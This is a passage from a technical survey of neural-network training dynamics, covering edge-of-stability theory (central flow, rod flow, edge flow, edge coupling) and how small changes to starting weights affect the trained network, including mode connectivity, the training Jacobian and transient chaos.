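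Hessian eigenvalues take a lot of compute to calculate for large language models, so Kalra and colleagues used a measure that needs less in their study of OLMo-2. They look for the smallest step size η_c at which moving in the direction of the optimizer's next update raises the loss. The critical sharpness is 2/η_c, and finding it takes five or six evaluations of the loss. For plain gradient descent on a locally quadratic loss, the critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian eigenvalues, weighted by the squared components of the gradient along their eigenvectors, so it can't exceed the sharpness.

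They first trained GPT-style transformers with AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay, on a warmup-stable-decay schedule. With weight decay of strength γ, the limit on the preconditioned sharpness becomes (2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁). The preconditioned sharpness fell during warmup, stayed at the limit while the step size was constant, and rose when the step size decayed. The critical sharpness followed the same pattern, somewhat below the limit. In the public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, the critical sharpness fell quickly at the start, then rose through the rest of pretraining and mid-training.

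The step size of OLMo-2 decreased throughout that rise, so the limit was rising too. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) separates the two effects better because it includes two models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM 3B, that were trained for a long time at a constant step size. A proxy for their sharpness stayed flat during that time and rose steeply once the step size began to fall. The developers chose when to lower the step size, so the timing suggests that lowering it caused the rise.

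This is good evidence that the step size controls curvature in models with billions of parameters, but weaker evidence that they train exactly at a stability limit. None of these studies computed the preconditioned sharpness of the large models and compared it with the threshold, and the thresholds for Adam with minibatches are less certain than those for full-batch training.

### Why does the sharpness rise?

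The two-parameter network with loss (1 − xy)²/2 illustrates part of the reason sharpness rises during training. Along the flow from x = y close to 0, the sharpness falls from 1 to 0.5 and then rises to 2. Near a perfect fit, it is approximately x² + y², the squared length of the output's gradient. The derivative of the output with respect to one layer contains the weights of the other, so the sharpness grows as the weights grow to fit the target. Cohen and colleagues observed that progressive sharpening in real networks also comes mainly from growth in the gradients of the outputs. This does not explain why the sharpness grows so persistently, or why it grew by a factor of 350 in the VGG network.

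Several groups have proved that progressive sharpening occurs in small models. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026) lists deep linear networks among the proven cases and says that a quantitative explanation for realistic nonlinear networks is still missing. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) solves a deep linear model exactly and finds that sharpening occurs when the label noise is unevenly distributed. This explanation applies to fairly small step sizes and doesn't produce an edge of stability.

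The newest result is for a nonlinear model. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (October 2026) proves that for suitable starting points and step sizes of at least 0.9, the sharpness increases at every step until it exceeds 2/η. The sharpness increases because the predictions become less confident, which moves them to where the logistic loss curves most. This differs from the growth in output gradients that Cohen and colleagues saw, so progressive sharpening may have more than one cause.

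## Can a smooth flow describe training at the stability limit?

At the stability limit, gradient descent jumps from one side of a valley to the other at every step. With a single sharp direction, no smooth flow of the same parameters can do this. A flow with complex-valued parameters can reproduce the jumps for a while, but Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* that it still fails to follow the long-term path. The jumps are also hard to follow in detail because, when k Hessian eigenvalues have reached 2/η, on the order of k² quantities interact, often chaotically.

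The midpoint of two consecutive iterates moves much more smoothly than the iterates themselves, because successive jumps nearly cancel. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for a differential equation, which they call the central flow, to describe the average path.

### The central flow

Suppose first that only one eigenvalue has reached 2/η. Write the parameters as θ + xu, where θ is now the average position, u is the leading unit eigenvector of the Hessian and x is the displacement, which averages to zero. The gradient there, expanded as in the self-stabilization argument, is about ∇L + xSu + (x²/2)∇S, where S is the sharpness at θ. Averaging over the oscillation removes the second term but not the third. If σ² is the average of x², the average position follows

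dθ/dt = −∇L − (σ²/2)∇S.

The oscillation thus acts as a penalty on sharpness, whose strength σ² is still unknown. To find it, Cohen and colleagues used the experimental fact that the sharpness stops rising at 2/η. By the chain rule,

dS/dt = α − βσ²/2,

where α = −∇L · ∇S and β = ‖∇S‖², as in the self-stabilization model. Setting this to zero gives σ² = 2α/β, which is also the value of x² at the fixed point of that model. In the earlier example, with α = 0.04, β = 800 and η = 0.01, σ is 0.01. The oscillation then adds σ²/η = 0.01 to the loss on average.

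Substituting σ² back gives

dθ/dt = −∇L + (∇L · n)n,  with n = ∇S/‖∇S‖.

This is essentially a continuous-time version of the constrained path that Damian and colleagues had found. It is gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. Inside the region, it is ordinary gradient flow. When it reaches the boundary, it moves along it, and it returns to the interior if gradient flow would lower the sharpness.

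With a larger step size η, each step covers more flow time, so training moves faster, but the permitted region shrinks.

Unlike the earlier theory, the central flow also covers several sharp directions. The average of x² then becomes a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how strongly the parameters oscillate in each direction. The flow is

dθ/dt = −∇L − ½∇⟨H, Σ⟩,

where ⟨H, Σ⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries and the gradient treats Σ as fixed. Three conditions determine Σ:

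- No eigenvalue of the Hessian may rise above 2/η.
- The oscillation involves only eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is exactly 2/η.
- Σ is positive semidefinite, since a variance cannot be negative.

Finding the matrix Σ that meets these conditions is a semidefinite complementarity problem with a unique solution. The predicted average loss is L(θ) + tr(Σ)/η.

### Tests on networks

Cohen and colleagues started gradient descent and the central flow from the same parameters and compared them throughout training. They trained a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer to classify a subset of CIFAR-10, and three sequence models (an LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba model) to sort. They tested each architecture with squared loss and with cross-entropy.

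The central flow generally stayed close to gradient descent, while gradient flow drifted away from it once the sharpness reached 2/η. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the oscillation in each sharp direction, even when the oscillation looked erratic. The squared-gradient penalty that improves gradient flow for small steps made it only slightly more accurate before the stability limit, and the correction failed once training reached that limit.

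The central flow matched gradient descent less closely as the step size grew. At very large step sizes, gradient descent sometimes diverged in the middle of training, which the central flow never did. Large spikes in the gradient could also separate the two paths. The flow was often less accurate with cross-entropy than with squared loss, and its accuracy fell as the researchers gradually changed a smooth GELU activation into ReLU. That drop is not surprising, because the derivation uses third derivatives of the loss and ReLU has a kink.

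These networks were all small because following the central flow takes far more computation than training. Cohen and colleagues expect the flow to work at larger scales, since the oscillations look similar there, but they could not test this.

### A limit that produces the central flow

The argument for the central flow relies on an informal average and on an observation about where the sharpness settles. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, looked for a limit in which gradient descent itself turns into the central flow. Letting η go to zero does not work, because 2/η then goes to infinity and the sharpness never reaches it. He kept η fixed and wrote the loss as

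L = g + εh.

Here g has a valley of minima with steep walls, h tilts the valley floor, and ε is small. Gradient descent with step size εη on the loss g/ε + h produces the same iterates, so a small ε also means a valley that is very sharp compared with the slope of its floor.

His minimal example has two parameters:

g = ½(y + ζx)x²,  h = −x − y.

The valley floor is the line x = 0 with y > 0. On it the sharpness of g is simply y, and h pushes y upward, so moving down the valley increases the sharpness. One step of gradient descent is

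x → x − η(xy + (3ζ/2)x² − ε),  y → y + η(ε − x²/2).

With η = 0.3 and ζ = 1, the stability limit is 2/η ≈ 6.67. While y is below this limit, x stays close to zero and y rises by about 0.3ε per step. Near the limit, we can write x = (−1)ᵏ√ε a and y = 2/η + √ε b. To leading order, each step then changes a by √ε ηab and b by √ε η(1 − a²/2). These changes produce the self-stabilization cycle again. Over a complete cycle, b returns to its starting value, so a² averages 2 and y stays near 2/η.

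The motion has three timescales, of order 1, ε^(−1/2) and ε^(−1) steps. For η = 0.3 they work out as follows:

| Motion | Steps at ε = 0.01 | Steps at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| One jump across the valley and back | 2 | 2 |
| One self-stabilization cycle of small amplitude | 150 | 1,500 |
| Rise of y by 1 along the valley floor | 330 | 33,000 |

Berthier separated the three time scales with the method of multiple scales, a standard tool for equations with a small parameter. The method treats k, √ε k and εk as independent variables, expands x and y in powers of √ε, and rules out terms that would grow without bound. The leading term is the central flow, in which y rises steadily to 2/η and stops. The oscillation and the cycle appear in the next term, of size √ε, so they shrink as ε does. For the general case, the calculation also defines the average in σ² precisely, as an average over one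 self-stabilization cycle, during which the slow position hardly changes.

In the minimal example, the central flow stops when it reaches the limit. Another example has two parameters y₁ and y₂ along the valley, sharpness 3 + √(y₁² + y₂²), and a tilt that pushes y₁ upward. At η = 0.3, the part of the valley within the limit is a disc of radius 3.67. From (0, 2), the central flow moves straight to the edge of the disc at about (3.07, 2), then follows the edge toward (3.67, 0), where y₁ is largest.

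In the minimal example, whether the cycles die out depends on ζ, which measures how much the curvature differs between the two sides of the valley. The cycles' energy, a measure of their size, changes at a rate proportional to 2 − 9ζ². They therefore shrink at ζ = 1, but if ζ² is below 2/9, they grow until the expansion no longer applies. In networks with one sharp direction, the cycles seem to shrink consistently, but nobody has explained which property of network losses causes this.

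With two or more sharp directions, the fluctuations persist. Holding all their eigenvalues at 2/η generally requires a matrix Σ of rank higher than one, but at any moment the parameters oscillate along a single line, which gives a matrix of rank one. The oscillation therefore has to keep changing so that these matrices average to Σ. When Berthier trained a network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 images, the fluctuations shrank while one eigenvalue was at the limit, then grew and stayed large when a second reached it.

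This derivation is formal, so it does not prove that gradient descent converges to the central flow or bound the error. Berthier describes his results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence. He assumes that the valley floor is straight and that the limiting path stays where the sharpness is at most 2/η.

He also shows how the second assumption can fail. Without the term −x in h, nothing in the minimal example pushes the parameters off the valley floor. x shrinks exponentially before the stability limit is reached, so y keeps climbing long after that point before x is large enough to affect it. At ε = 0.03, the sharpness had risen so far by then that the run diverged. He conjectures that the central flow needs some disturbance across the valley, such as a sideways slope, noise or rounding errors.

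### Models that keep the self-stabilization cycle

The central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η, so it does not reproduce the overshoot and loss spikes that occur when training first reaches the limit. Three other models average out only the jumps between consecutive steps and keep the slower cycle.

Rod flow, which Eric Regis and Sinho Chewi proposed in early 2026, treats two consecutive iterates as the ends of a rod. It follows the midpoint θ of the rod and half the difference between its ends. In the original version, this half-difference included the steady progress of training as well as the oscillation. While the oscillation was still small, the steady progress dominated, and the model failed to stabilize when the sharpness first crossed 2/η. Regis and Chewi (2026) corrected this in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*. If δ is the oscillating part of the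 half-difference, the new equations are

dθ/dt = −½[∇L(θ + δ) + ∇L(θ − δ)],

dδ/dt = ½[∇L(θ + δ) − ∇L(θ − δ)] − (2/η)δ.

On a parabola with curvature λ, the second equation becomes dδ/dt = (λ − 2/η)δ, so the rod grows when λ is above the stability limit 2/η and shrinks when λ is below it.

*Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) uses the same equation for the midpoint but splits δ into a length x and a direction u. The direction turns toward the leading eigenvector of the Hessian, and the length obeys dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x. Antonin Chodron de Courcel's mean-fluctuation model (2026) is the third of these finer descriptions.

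The central flow, rod flow and edge flow differ considerably in the work they need:

| Model | Tracks | Main computation at each integration step |
|---|---|---|
| Central flow | Average position | Leading eigenvectors, gradients of their eigenvalues, and the problem that determines Σ |
| Rod flow (new version) | Midpoint and half-difference | Two gradients |
| Edge flow | Midpoint, direction and length | Two gradients and one Hessian–vector product |

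One integration step of edge flow takes about three times as much computation as a step of gradient descent. Marion used eight integration steps per gradient descent step in most of his experiments, so edge flow took about 24 times as much computation as gradient descent in those experiments.

Rod flow and edge flow need a lower bound on the size of the oscillation. Without one, the oscillation decays to almost nothing before training reaches the stability limit and then takes too long to grow back, much as in Berthier's failing example. Regis and Chewi found that in real training, rounding errors of about 10⁻⁸ in the stored parameters keep the oscillation from dying out.

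Marion compared edge flow with the central flow on a convolutional network trained on 1,000 images. Both predicted the loss well, and they stayed closer to each other than to gradient descent. Edge flow also reproduced how the sharpness overshoots 2/η and then oscillates around it with decreasing amplitude, though the timing of the oscillations was sometimes off.

He then used the model to investigate the loss spikes at the onset. In a small fully connected network, integrating edge flow with finer steps removed the spikes but left the self-stabilization unchanged. Raising the lower bound on the oscillation also made the spikes smaller, because the oscillation then needed less time to grow. Such spikes therefore seem to come from taking a sharp turn in large steps, and adding a little noise along the sharpest direction might reduce them. He has not tested this in large-scale training.

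Regis and Chewi compared all four models with full-batch gradient descent on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared loss. The networks had between 31,000 and 157,000 parameters. For a fully connected network and a convolutional network, the comparison began 1,000 steps before the sharpness reached 2/η and ended 3,000 steps after. For a vision transformer, the comparison was half as long.

Every model stayed more than ten times closer to the midpoint of the iterates than gradient flow did. Rod flow was the most accurate on the first two networks, where it was three to four times closer than the next best model. On the vision transformer, all the models were within a factor of two of each other, and the central flow was slightly closer than the rest.

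In a longer run of the fully connected network, the errors of rod flow and the central flow grew about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the stability limit, then roughly doubled when a third did. Both flows still stayed over ten times closer to gradient descent than gradient flow did.

Berthier, however, argues that the finer models improve only slightly on the simpler central flow, because they often get the size or timing of the cycles wrong. His comparison predates the corrected rod flow, which did considerably better on two of the three networks. The central flow may well be enough to describe the loss over thousands of steps, but describing what happens when training first reaches the stability limit requires a model that includes the cycle.

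### The edge coupling

Rod flow and the central flow came from different assumptions, but both follow from a single function of two points. Elon Litman introduced it in *The Origin of Edge of Stability* and called it the edge coupling:

A(θ, θ′) = L(θ) + L(θ′) − ‖θ − θ′‖²/(2η).

Setting its gradient with respect to θ to zero gives ∇L(θ) = (θ − θ′)/η, or

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ) = G(θ).

By symmetry, the gradient with respect to θ′ is zero when θ = G(θ′). Both equations hold at a critical point of A, so gradient descent sends θ and θ′ to each other. They either coincide at a fixed point or form a period-two orbit. For example, on the parabola λx²/2 with ηλ = 2, the edge coupling is λ(x + x′)²/4. Its critical points are the pairs with x′ = −x, which are the orbits found earlier.

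To obtain rod flow, Regis and Chewi wrote the two points as θ + δ and θ − δ and halved the function:

Ψ(θ, δ) = ½[L(θ + δ) + L(θ − δ)] − ‖δ‖²/η.

Rod flow moves θ downhill on Ψ and δ uphill. A parabola with curvature λ, where Ψ = λθ²/2 + (λ/2 − 1/η)δ², shows why the directions are opposite. Below the stability limit, the coefficient of δ² is negative, so moving uphill takes δ to zero, just as the oscillation of gradient descent dies out.

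For the central flow, they replaced the loss around θ by its quadratic approximation. Then δ enters only through the matrix δδᵀ, and replacing that with a general covariance matrix Σ gives

L(θ) + ½⟨H − (2/η)I, Σ⟩.

The maximum over Σ depends on the sharpness. If the sharpness is below 2/η, the maximum is at Σ = 0, which leaves gradient flow. If it is above 2/η, there is no maximum. If it is exactly 2/η, every Σ confined to the sharp directions attains the maximum, and the requirement that the sharpness not rise above 2/η then determines which one to use. Moving θ downhill with this Σ gives exactly the central flow.

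This suggests that the central flow is rod flow averaged over the self-stabilization cycle. Regis and Chewi tested this on a network with two sharp directions. A rod points in only one direction at a time, but it turns toward whichever is currently sharper, so it swings between the two. They averaged the matrix δδᵀ over increasingly long windows and compared the result with Σ. A normalized distance between the two matrices, near zero when they agree, fell from 0.69 for a single step to 0.06 for a window of 250 steps.

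### Adaptive optimizers

Cohen and colleagues also derived a central flow for RMSProp, in which the oscillation both penalizes curvature and increases v, the running average of squared gradients. When the step size η is large, doubling it doubles the size of the oscillation and quadruples v, so the effective step size η/√v hardly changes.

The curvature penalty sped up training. Removing it from the flow let the parameters move into sharper regions, where the steps became smaller and the loss fell more slowly. In plain gradient descent the step size is fixed, so avoiding sharp regions brings no such benefit.

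Regis and Chewi extended both flows to Adam. Their edge coupling compares pairs of states, each with a position and a momentum, and measures distances using Adam's divisors. The running average v of squared gradients needs no oscillating part, because squaring a gradient removes its sign. The resulting central flow keeps the preconditioned sharpness at or below Adam's stability limit.

They tested the flows on the same three kinds of network with standard settings, including β₁ = 0.9 for the momentum. Rod flow and the central flow were 20 to 30 times closer to Adam's path than a flow without oscillations on the fully connected network and the vision transformer, and about six times closer on the convolutional network. The central flow's error was only 10 to 40 per cent larger than rod flow's. The earlier rod flow for Adam worked only up to about β₁ = 0.8. Regis and Chewi suspect it failed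 at higher values because steady progress makes up a larger share of the momentum as β₁ increases, which hid the oscillation.

So far these models cover only full-batch training. Cohen and colleagues point out that with minibatches, the parameters may not fluctuate around a single deterministic path, although a flow might still predict the loss curve or the network's outputs.

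## Do nearby starting points lead to the same trained network?

Two training runs of the same network on the same data rarely end with the same parameters. The initial weights are usually random, the examples arrive in random order, and parallel hardware can round the same sum differently from run to run. Whether this matters depends on how much training magnifies small differences, and on which differences in the parameters affect what the network does.

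### Two meanings of "basin"

Researchers often say that two runs "end in the same basin", but "basin" has two meanings. It can be short for the basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to a solution. Many papers on neural networks instead use it for a region of low loss around a solution. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) distinguishes the two.

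One low-loss region can contain parts of many basins of attraction. For example, the loss (1 − xy)²/2 is low everywhere near a branch of the hyperbola xy = 1. Under gradient flow, each point on the branch attracts only the points on one curve, where x² − y² has the same value as at that minimum. Nearby starting points therefore usually end at different minima.

A basin of attraction can also extend far beyond the low-loss region, or exclude most of it. On the two-valley loss with η = 0.5, the basin of the minimum at −1 includes x = 2, which is beyond the other minimum. If a minimum is sharper than 2/η, the points around it have low loss, but gradient descent converges to it from almost none of them. A loss shaped like a wide funnel with a narrow slot at the bottom has a large basin of attraction but only a small low-loss region.

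### Copies trained on different data orders

Two trained networks are linearly connected if the loss stays low along the straight line between their parameters. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used this property to test when the order of the data stops affecting the outcome. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own random data order and data augmentation. They measured the error at 30 points on the line between the two trained copies. The error barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error at its ends. They counted the copies as linearly connected if the barrier, averaged over nine pairs of runs, was below 2 percentage points.

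| Network | Data | Copies are linearly connected if they split after |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0 steps |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 steps (1.5% of training) |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps (3%) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 28 epochs (16%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18 epochs (20%) |

When the copies split at the start of training, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing for every network except LeNet. The table shows test error. When measured by training error, ResNet-50 had to train longer before the split to become stable, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any splitting point tested.

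Copies that split later also have less time to move apart. To rule this out as the explanation, Frankle and colleagues restarted the step-size schedule after the split and gave every copy a full training run. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16 the barriers were the same as before, so they depended on the state of the network at the split rather than on the training time left.

### A single small change

Different data orders push the copies apart at every step. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) instead changed the weights of one copy once, then trained both copies with the same data order and augmentation, using deterministic arithmetic. Without the change, the copies ended up exactly the same.

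Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and found that changing the weights at the start of training by 0.01 per cent of their size produced a large barrier in the training loss. Changing a single weight was enough, even though such a change is well below the noise from hardware rounding. The same changes produced much smaller barriers when made 0.5 per cent of the way through training, at step 125 of 25,000. Halfway through, only changes of about 10 per cent of the size of the initial weights left a barrier. Much of the sensitivity therefore disappears while the step size is still warming up, which took 500 steps in these runs.

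Kwok and colleagues compared changes along the gradient of a random minibatch with changes in random directions. At the start of training, both produced large barriers. Later in training, random directions produced smaller ones. A longer warmup and a wider, shallower network each reduced the barriers, but even together they did not eliminate them at the start. The paper's main text reports effects of batch size and weight decay that are the opposite of those in its appendix.

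Pretrained networks were much less sensitive. The researchers pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned two copies on CIFAR-10 that differed by a small change made at the start of fine-tuning. A change of 0.001 per cent left the copies 39.4 apart at the end, and a change a thousand times larger left them 40.4 apart. The barrier was 0.00 in both cases, so the copies remained linearly connected. The same architecture trained from random weights developed large barriers.

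More pretraining does not always make fine-tuning more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of five tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. Fine-tuning OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on mathematics problems was also sometimes less stable after more pretraining. These results are averages over only two runs each. Kwok and colleagues suspect that the longest-trained models had overfitted their pretraining data.

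### The training Jacobian

For small enough changes, one matrix describes how the endpoint depends on the start. The derivative of one gradient descent step is I − ηH, so by the chain rule the derivative of the final parameters with respect to the initial ones is

J = (I − ηHₖ₋₁) ⋯ (I − ηH₁)(I − ηH₀),

where Hⱼ is the Hessian at step j. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, call J the training Jacobian. It turns a tiny ball of starting points into an ellipsoid of endpoints. Its singular values are the factors by which training stretches or shrinks the ball along different directions.

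In the two-parameter network, we can calculate these factors for gradient flow. Moving the start along its own path has no effect on the endpoint, so one singular value is 0. Moving it at a right angle to the path changes x² − y², and the endpoint then moves by

‖θ₀‖/‖θ*‖

times as much, where θ₀ is the start and θ* the endpoint. From (0.01, 0.01) the factor is 0.01, so training almost erases the change. From (3, 3) it is 3. There is no such bound near the line y = −x, where an arbitrarily small change can send the flow to the other branch of the hyperbola.

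Belrose and Scherlis computed J for a network with 64 hidden units and 4,810 parameters, trained on small images of handwritten digits by minibatch gradient descent with momentum. The singular values fell into three groups, with no sharp boundaries between them:

| Group | Singular values | Approximate number | Effect on predictions for test digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic | Above 1, some by orders of magnitude | 500 | Clear |
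| Bulk | Very close to 1 | 3,000 | Almost none |
| Stable | Below 1 | 750 | Clear |

To measure the effect on predictions, they moved the final weights, rather than the initial ones, by one unit along each initial direction. In the bulk, this choice makes little difference because training barely changes a displacement's length or direction. In the chaotic group, training magnifies and partly rotates the displacement, so the test does not directly show how changing the initial weights would affect the predictions.

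The matrix predicted the endpoint correctly for displacements up to length 1,000 along a bulk direction, but the prediction failed somewhere between lengths 0.1 and 1 along the most strongly magnified direction.

Most directions in the bulk seem to have little effect on the network's output for the training images. The gradient along these directions is close to zero, so training barely changes the parameters along them. For example, if a pixel is blank in every image, the gradient for the 64 weights attached to it is always zero. The bulk was similar for different random starts and even for shuffled labels, but it almost disappeared when the training images were random noise. Changing the parameters along the bulk directions also clearly affected predictions for noise images and for digits with inverted colours.

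Most directions in this network are therefore harmless on ordinary digits, but a random change still has a large effect because part of it falls in the chaotic group. That group contains 500 of the 4,810 directions, so a typical random displacement has a component in that subspace about a third as long as the full displacement.

### Is training chaotic?

In chaotic motion, nearby trajectories separate exponentially, and the rate of separation is the Lyapunov exponent. In a system with many variables, the rate depends on the direction of the displacement. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) explains that the largest exponent eventually dominates. For a run of k steps, Farid gives the formula

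Λ = (1/k) ln σ,

where σ is the largest singular value of the product of the derivatives. For plain gradient descent this product is the training Jacobian. On the two-valley loss at η = 2, where each step triples an angle, Λ tends to ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

The standard definition of the exponent takes the limit of infinitely many steps. If training converges to a minimum that is stable for the given step size, σ normally stays bounded as k grows, so Λ cannot remain positive. In the example that starts at (3, 3), the final magnification is 3 after a hundred steps or a million. An exponent measured for successful training therefore applies to only part of the run.

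Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, trained an 83-parameter network to classify iris flowers by full-batch gradient descent. They shifted each initial weight by at most 10⁻⁸ and tracked the distance between the original and shifted runs. With η = 0.01, the distance rose and fell irregularly and then grew slowly, but never exponentially. With η = 1, it grew exponentially at first, with an average exponent of about 0.33, though the loss still approached zero. They discarded poor exponential fits and exponents below 0.05, about a tenth of the cases, so the average is somewhat too high for a typical start. With η = 5, the loss alternated between nearly periodic and irregular phases, and the network mostly failed to learn.

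Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, repeated the experiment on MNIST with about 50,000 parameters. At η = 10 the average exponent was 0.68. In the run shown in the paper, exponential growth lasted about 30 steps, long enough at that rate to magnify a difference about 700 million times. The distance between the networks then levelled off. Training reached 90 per cent test accuracy fastest at η ≈ 7.5, close to the step size above which almost every starting point showed exponential growth. This suggests that the sensitivity itself may speed up learning but does not establish it, since larger steps also cover more distance.

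The same group found in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) that they could recover the exponent and when the growth stops from a single number per step, computed from the distances between the network's weights at different times.

Kwok and colleagues, by contrast, found no exponential growth in either the distance between copies or the barrier in their ResNet-20 runs. The two findings may be compatible, since an exponential phase of a few dozen steps would be easy to miss in a run of 25,000. The final distance also hardly depended on the size of the initial change, as one would expect if the copies had separated early and the growth had then slowed.

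In all these experiments except those with very small steps, training depends strongly on the starting point. "Transient chaos" is a reasonable name for this when the distance between nearby runs grows exponentially for a while. Calling the whole run chaotic is harder to justify, because most runs slow down and settle. Practical training also usually changes the step size and the minibatch from step to step, so it does not iterate one fixed map. The full-batch runs that fluctuate at the stability limit without settling are better candidates for chaos in the strict sense.

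Small changes in the initial weights can also change the final loss and sharpness. Liang and Montúfar trained a three-layer ReLU network on two classes of CIFAR-10 with large steps and weight decay, and found that both quantities depend on the initial weights in fractal patterns.

### Paths between solutions

A curved path of low loss can connect two trained networks even when the straight line between them crosses a barrier. In 2018 Felix Draxler and colleagues, and separately Timur Garipov and colleagues, found such paths between independently trained image classifiers. Training and test loss stay approximately constant along these paths, according to *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022). Garipov's group used paths as simple as two straight segments, and trained the point where the segments meet to keep the loss low along the path.

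A network with two hidden units shows why a curve can succeed where a line fails. Let the loss be (1 − x₁y₁ − x₂y₂)²/2. The parameters (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) = (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) both fit perfectly. Halfway along the line between them, all four parameters are 1/2, the output is 1/2 and the loss is 1/8. But along the quarter circle

(cos t, cos t, sin t, sin t),

the output is cos²t + sin²t = 1, so the loss is zero all the way. Such paths are less surprising when the minima form a manifold of high dimension.

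The two solutions in this example are the same network with its hidden units listed in a different order. Reordering the units of a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, never changes the network's output. A layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ orderings, so two independent runs are very unlikely to produce matching ones. Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that suitably reordering the units would remove most barriers between independently trained networks.

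Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues developed practical methods for this in 2022. One of them, weight matching, reorders the units of one layer at a time to bring the two sets of weights as close together as possible, and repeats this until the order stops changing. They used it to remove the barrier between independently trained, very wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, but a barrier remained between narrower networks.

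Kwok and colleagues found that weight matching did not reduce the barriers in their perturbation experiments, even though the copies started almost identical. They conclude that the copies probably learned different functions. A better matching could still exist, because the method does not search all orderings of the neurons.

Reordering units is not enough to align transformers, because their attention layers also have continuous symmetries, such as the one between the query and key matrices. In 2025 Alexander Theus and colleagues used a wider set of transformations to find straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained models, for both vision transformers and GPT-2. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) also studies how the symmetries of attention relate to linear connectivity.

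*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines the region around a single language model by adding random displacements to its weights. The model's performance stayed almost the same up to a certain displacement size and then collapsed. Larger models tolerated larger displacements. Pretraining created a region in which basic abilities survive, and fine-tuning created regions for specific abilities such as mathematics, coding or safe behaviour. However, the loss always rose steeply in the worst directions, and fine-tuning designed to damage a model moved it in nearly those directions.

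A random displacement can be harmless even when the worst one of the same length is not, because a random direction hardly overlaps with a few steep ones. Suppose that a model has a billion parameters and that the loss has curvature 100 in ten directions and zero in the rest. In the quadratic approximation, a random displacement of length 1 raises the loss by about 0.0000005 on average, and the worst one raises it by 50. These regions are basins in the sense that the loss is low within them, so identifying them does not tell us which starting points lead to them.

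### Do separate regions mean different behaviour?

Fine-tuned language models provide the clearest evidence that nearby starting points can lead to different trained networks. In 2019 Thomas McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times to classify whether one sentence implies another, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test examples was always between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. But accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent on examples where the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first and so isn't implied by it, such as "the judge thanked the actor" and "the actor thanked the judge".

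Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues linked such differences to the loss surface in 2022. They studied models fine-tuned to judge implication, recognize paraphrases or judge grammar. On each task, the models formed clusters, with linear connections within each cluster and loss barriers between clusters. The clusters generalized differently on specially designed test sets. Models in one cluster responded mainly to which words the sentences contained, while those in another relied on rules of thumb about syntax.

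The connection between barriers and differences in behavior is not exact in either direction. Two networks that differ only in the order of their units behave identically, yet a barrier can separate them. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) recounts a result that networks that cannot be linearly connected work by different mechanisms, but any such result can hold only after accounting for reordered units. Networks without a barrier between them can also disagree on individual examples. In ResNet experiments by Kwok and colleagues, larger barriers went with larger differences in the last hidden representations. Pairs with larger differences also made more accurate ensembles, which average the two networks' outputs, but this relation with accuracy did not hold for fine-tuned vision transformers.

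Networks that make different predictions can be equally good. In 2023 Keller Jordan found that repeated runs of standard image classifiers differ little in accuracy on the distribution the test set is drawn from, even when their scores on a particular test set vary. In 2025 Oskar van der Wal and colleagues released 45 new pretraining runs of Pythia language models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Training was highly consistent across ten seeds per model size, apart from a few outliers.

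However, averages can hide larger differences on particular skills. Also in 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks that require generalizing to longer inputs. Performance across seeds fell into two groups, successful and unsuccessful, and the chance of success changed with model size. Random seeds therefore seem to matter least for average performance on familiar data and most when the training data don't determine which rule the network should learn.

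### How large is a low-loss region?

Training may find some kinds of solution more often than others because those solutions take up more of parameter space. Scherlis and Belrose call this the volume hypothesis. In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that training picks parameters at random, in proportion to how probable they are at initialization and how well they fit the data. They think this version is probably false for real networks, but find it plausible that volume influences which of several separate regions training reaches.

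To estimate the volume of a region, they start at the trained network and move in a random direction until the network's predictions have changed by an average KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) of more than 0.01. If r is the distance travelled and n the number of parameters, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions. The method covers only the points that a straight line from the trained network can reach without leaving the region.

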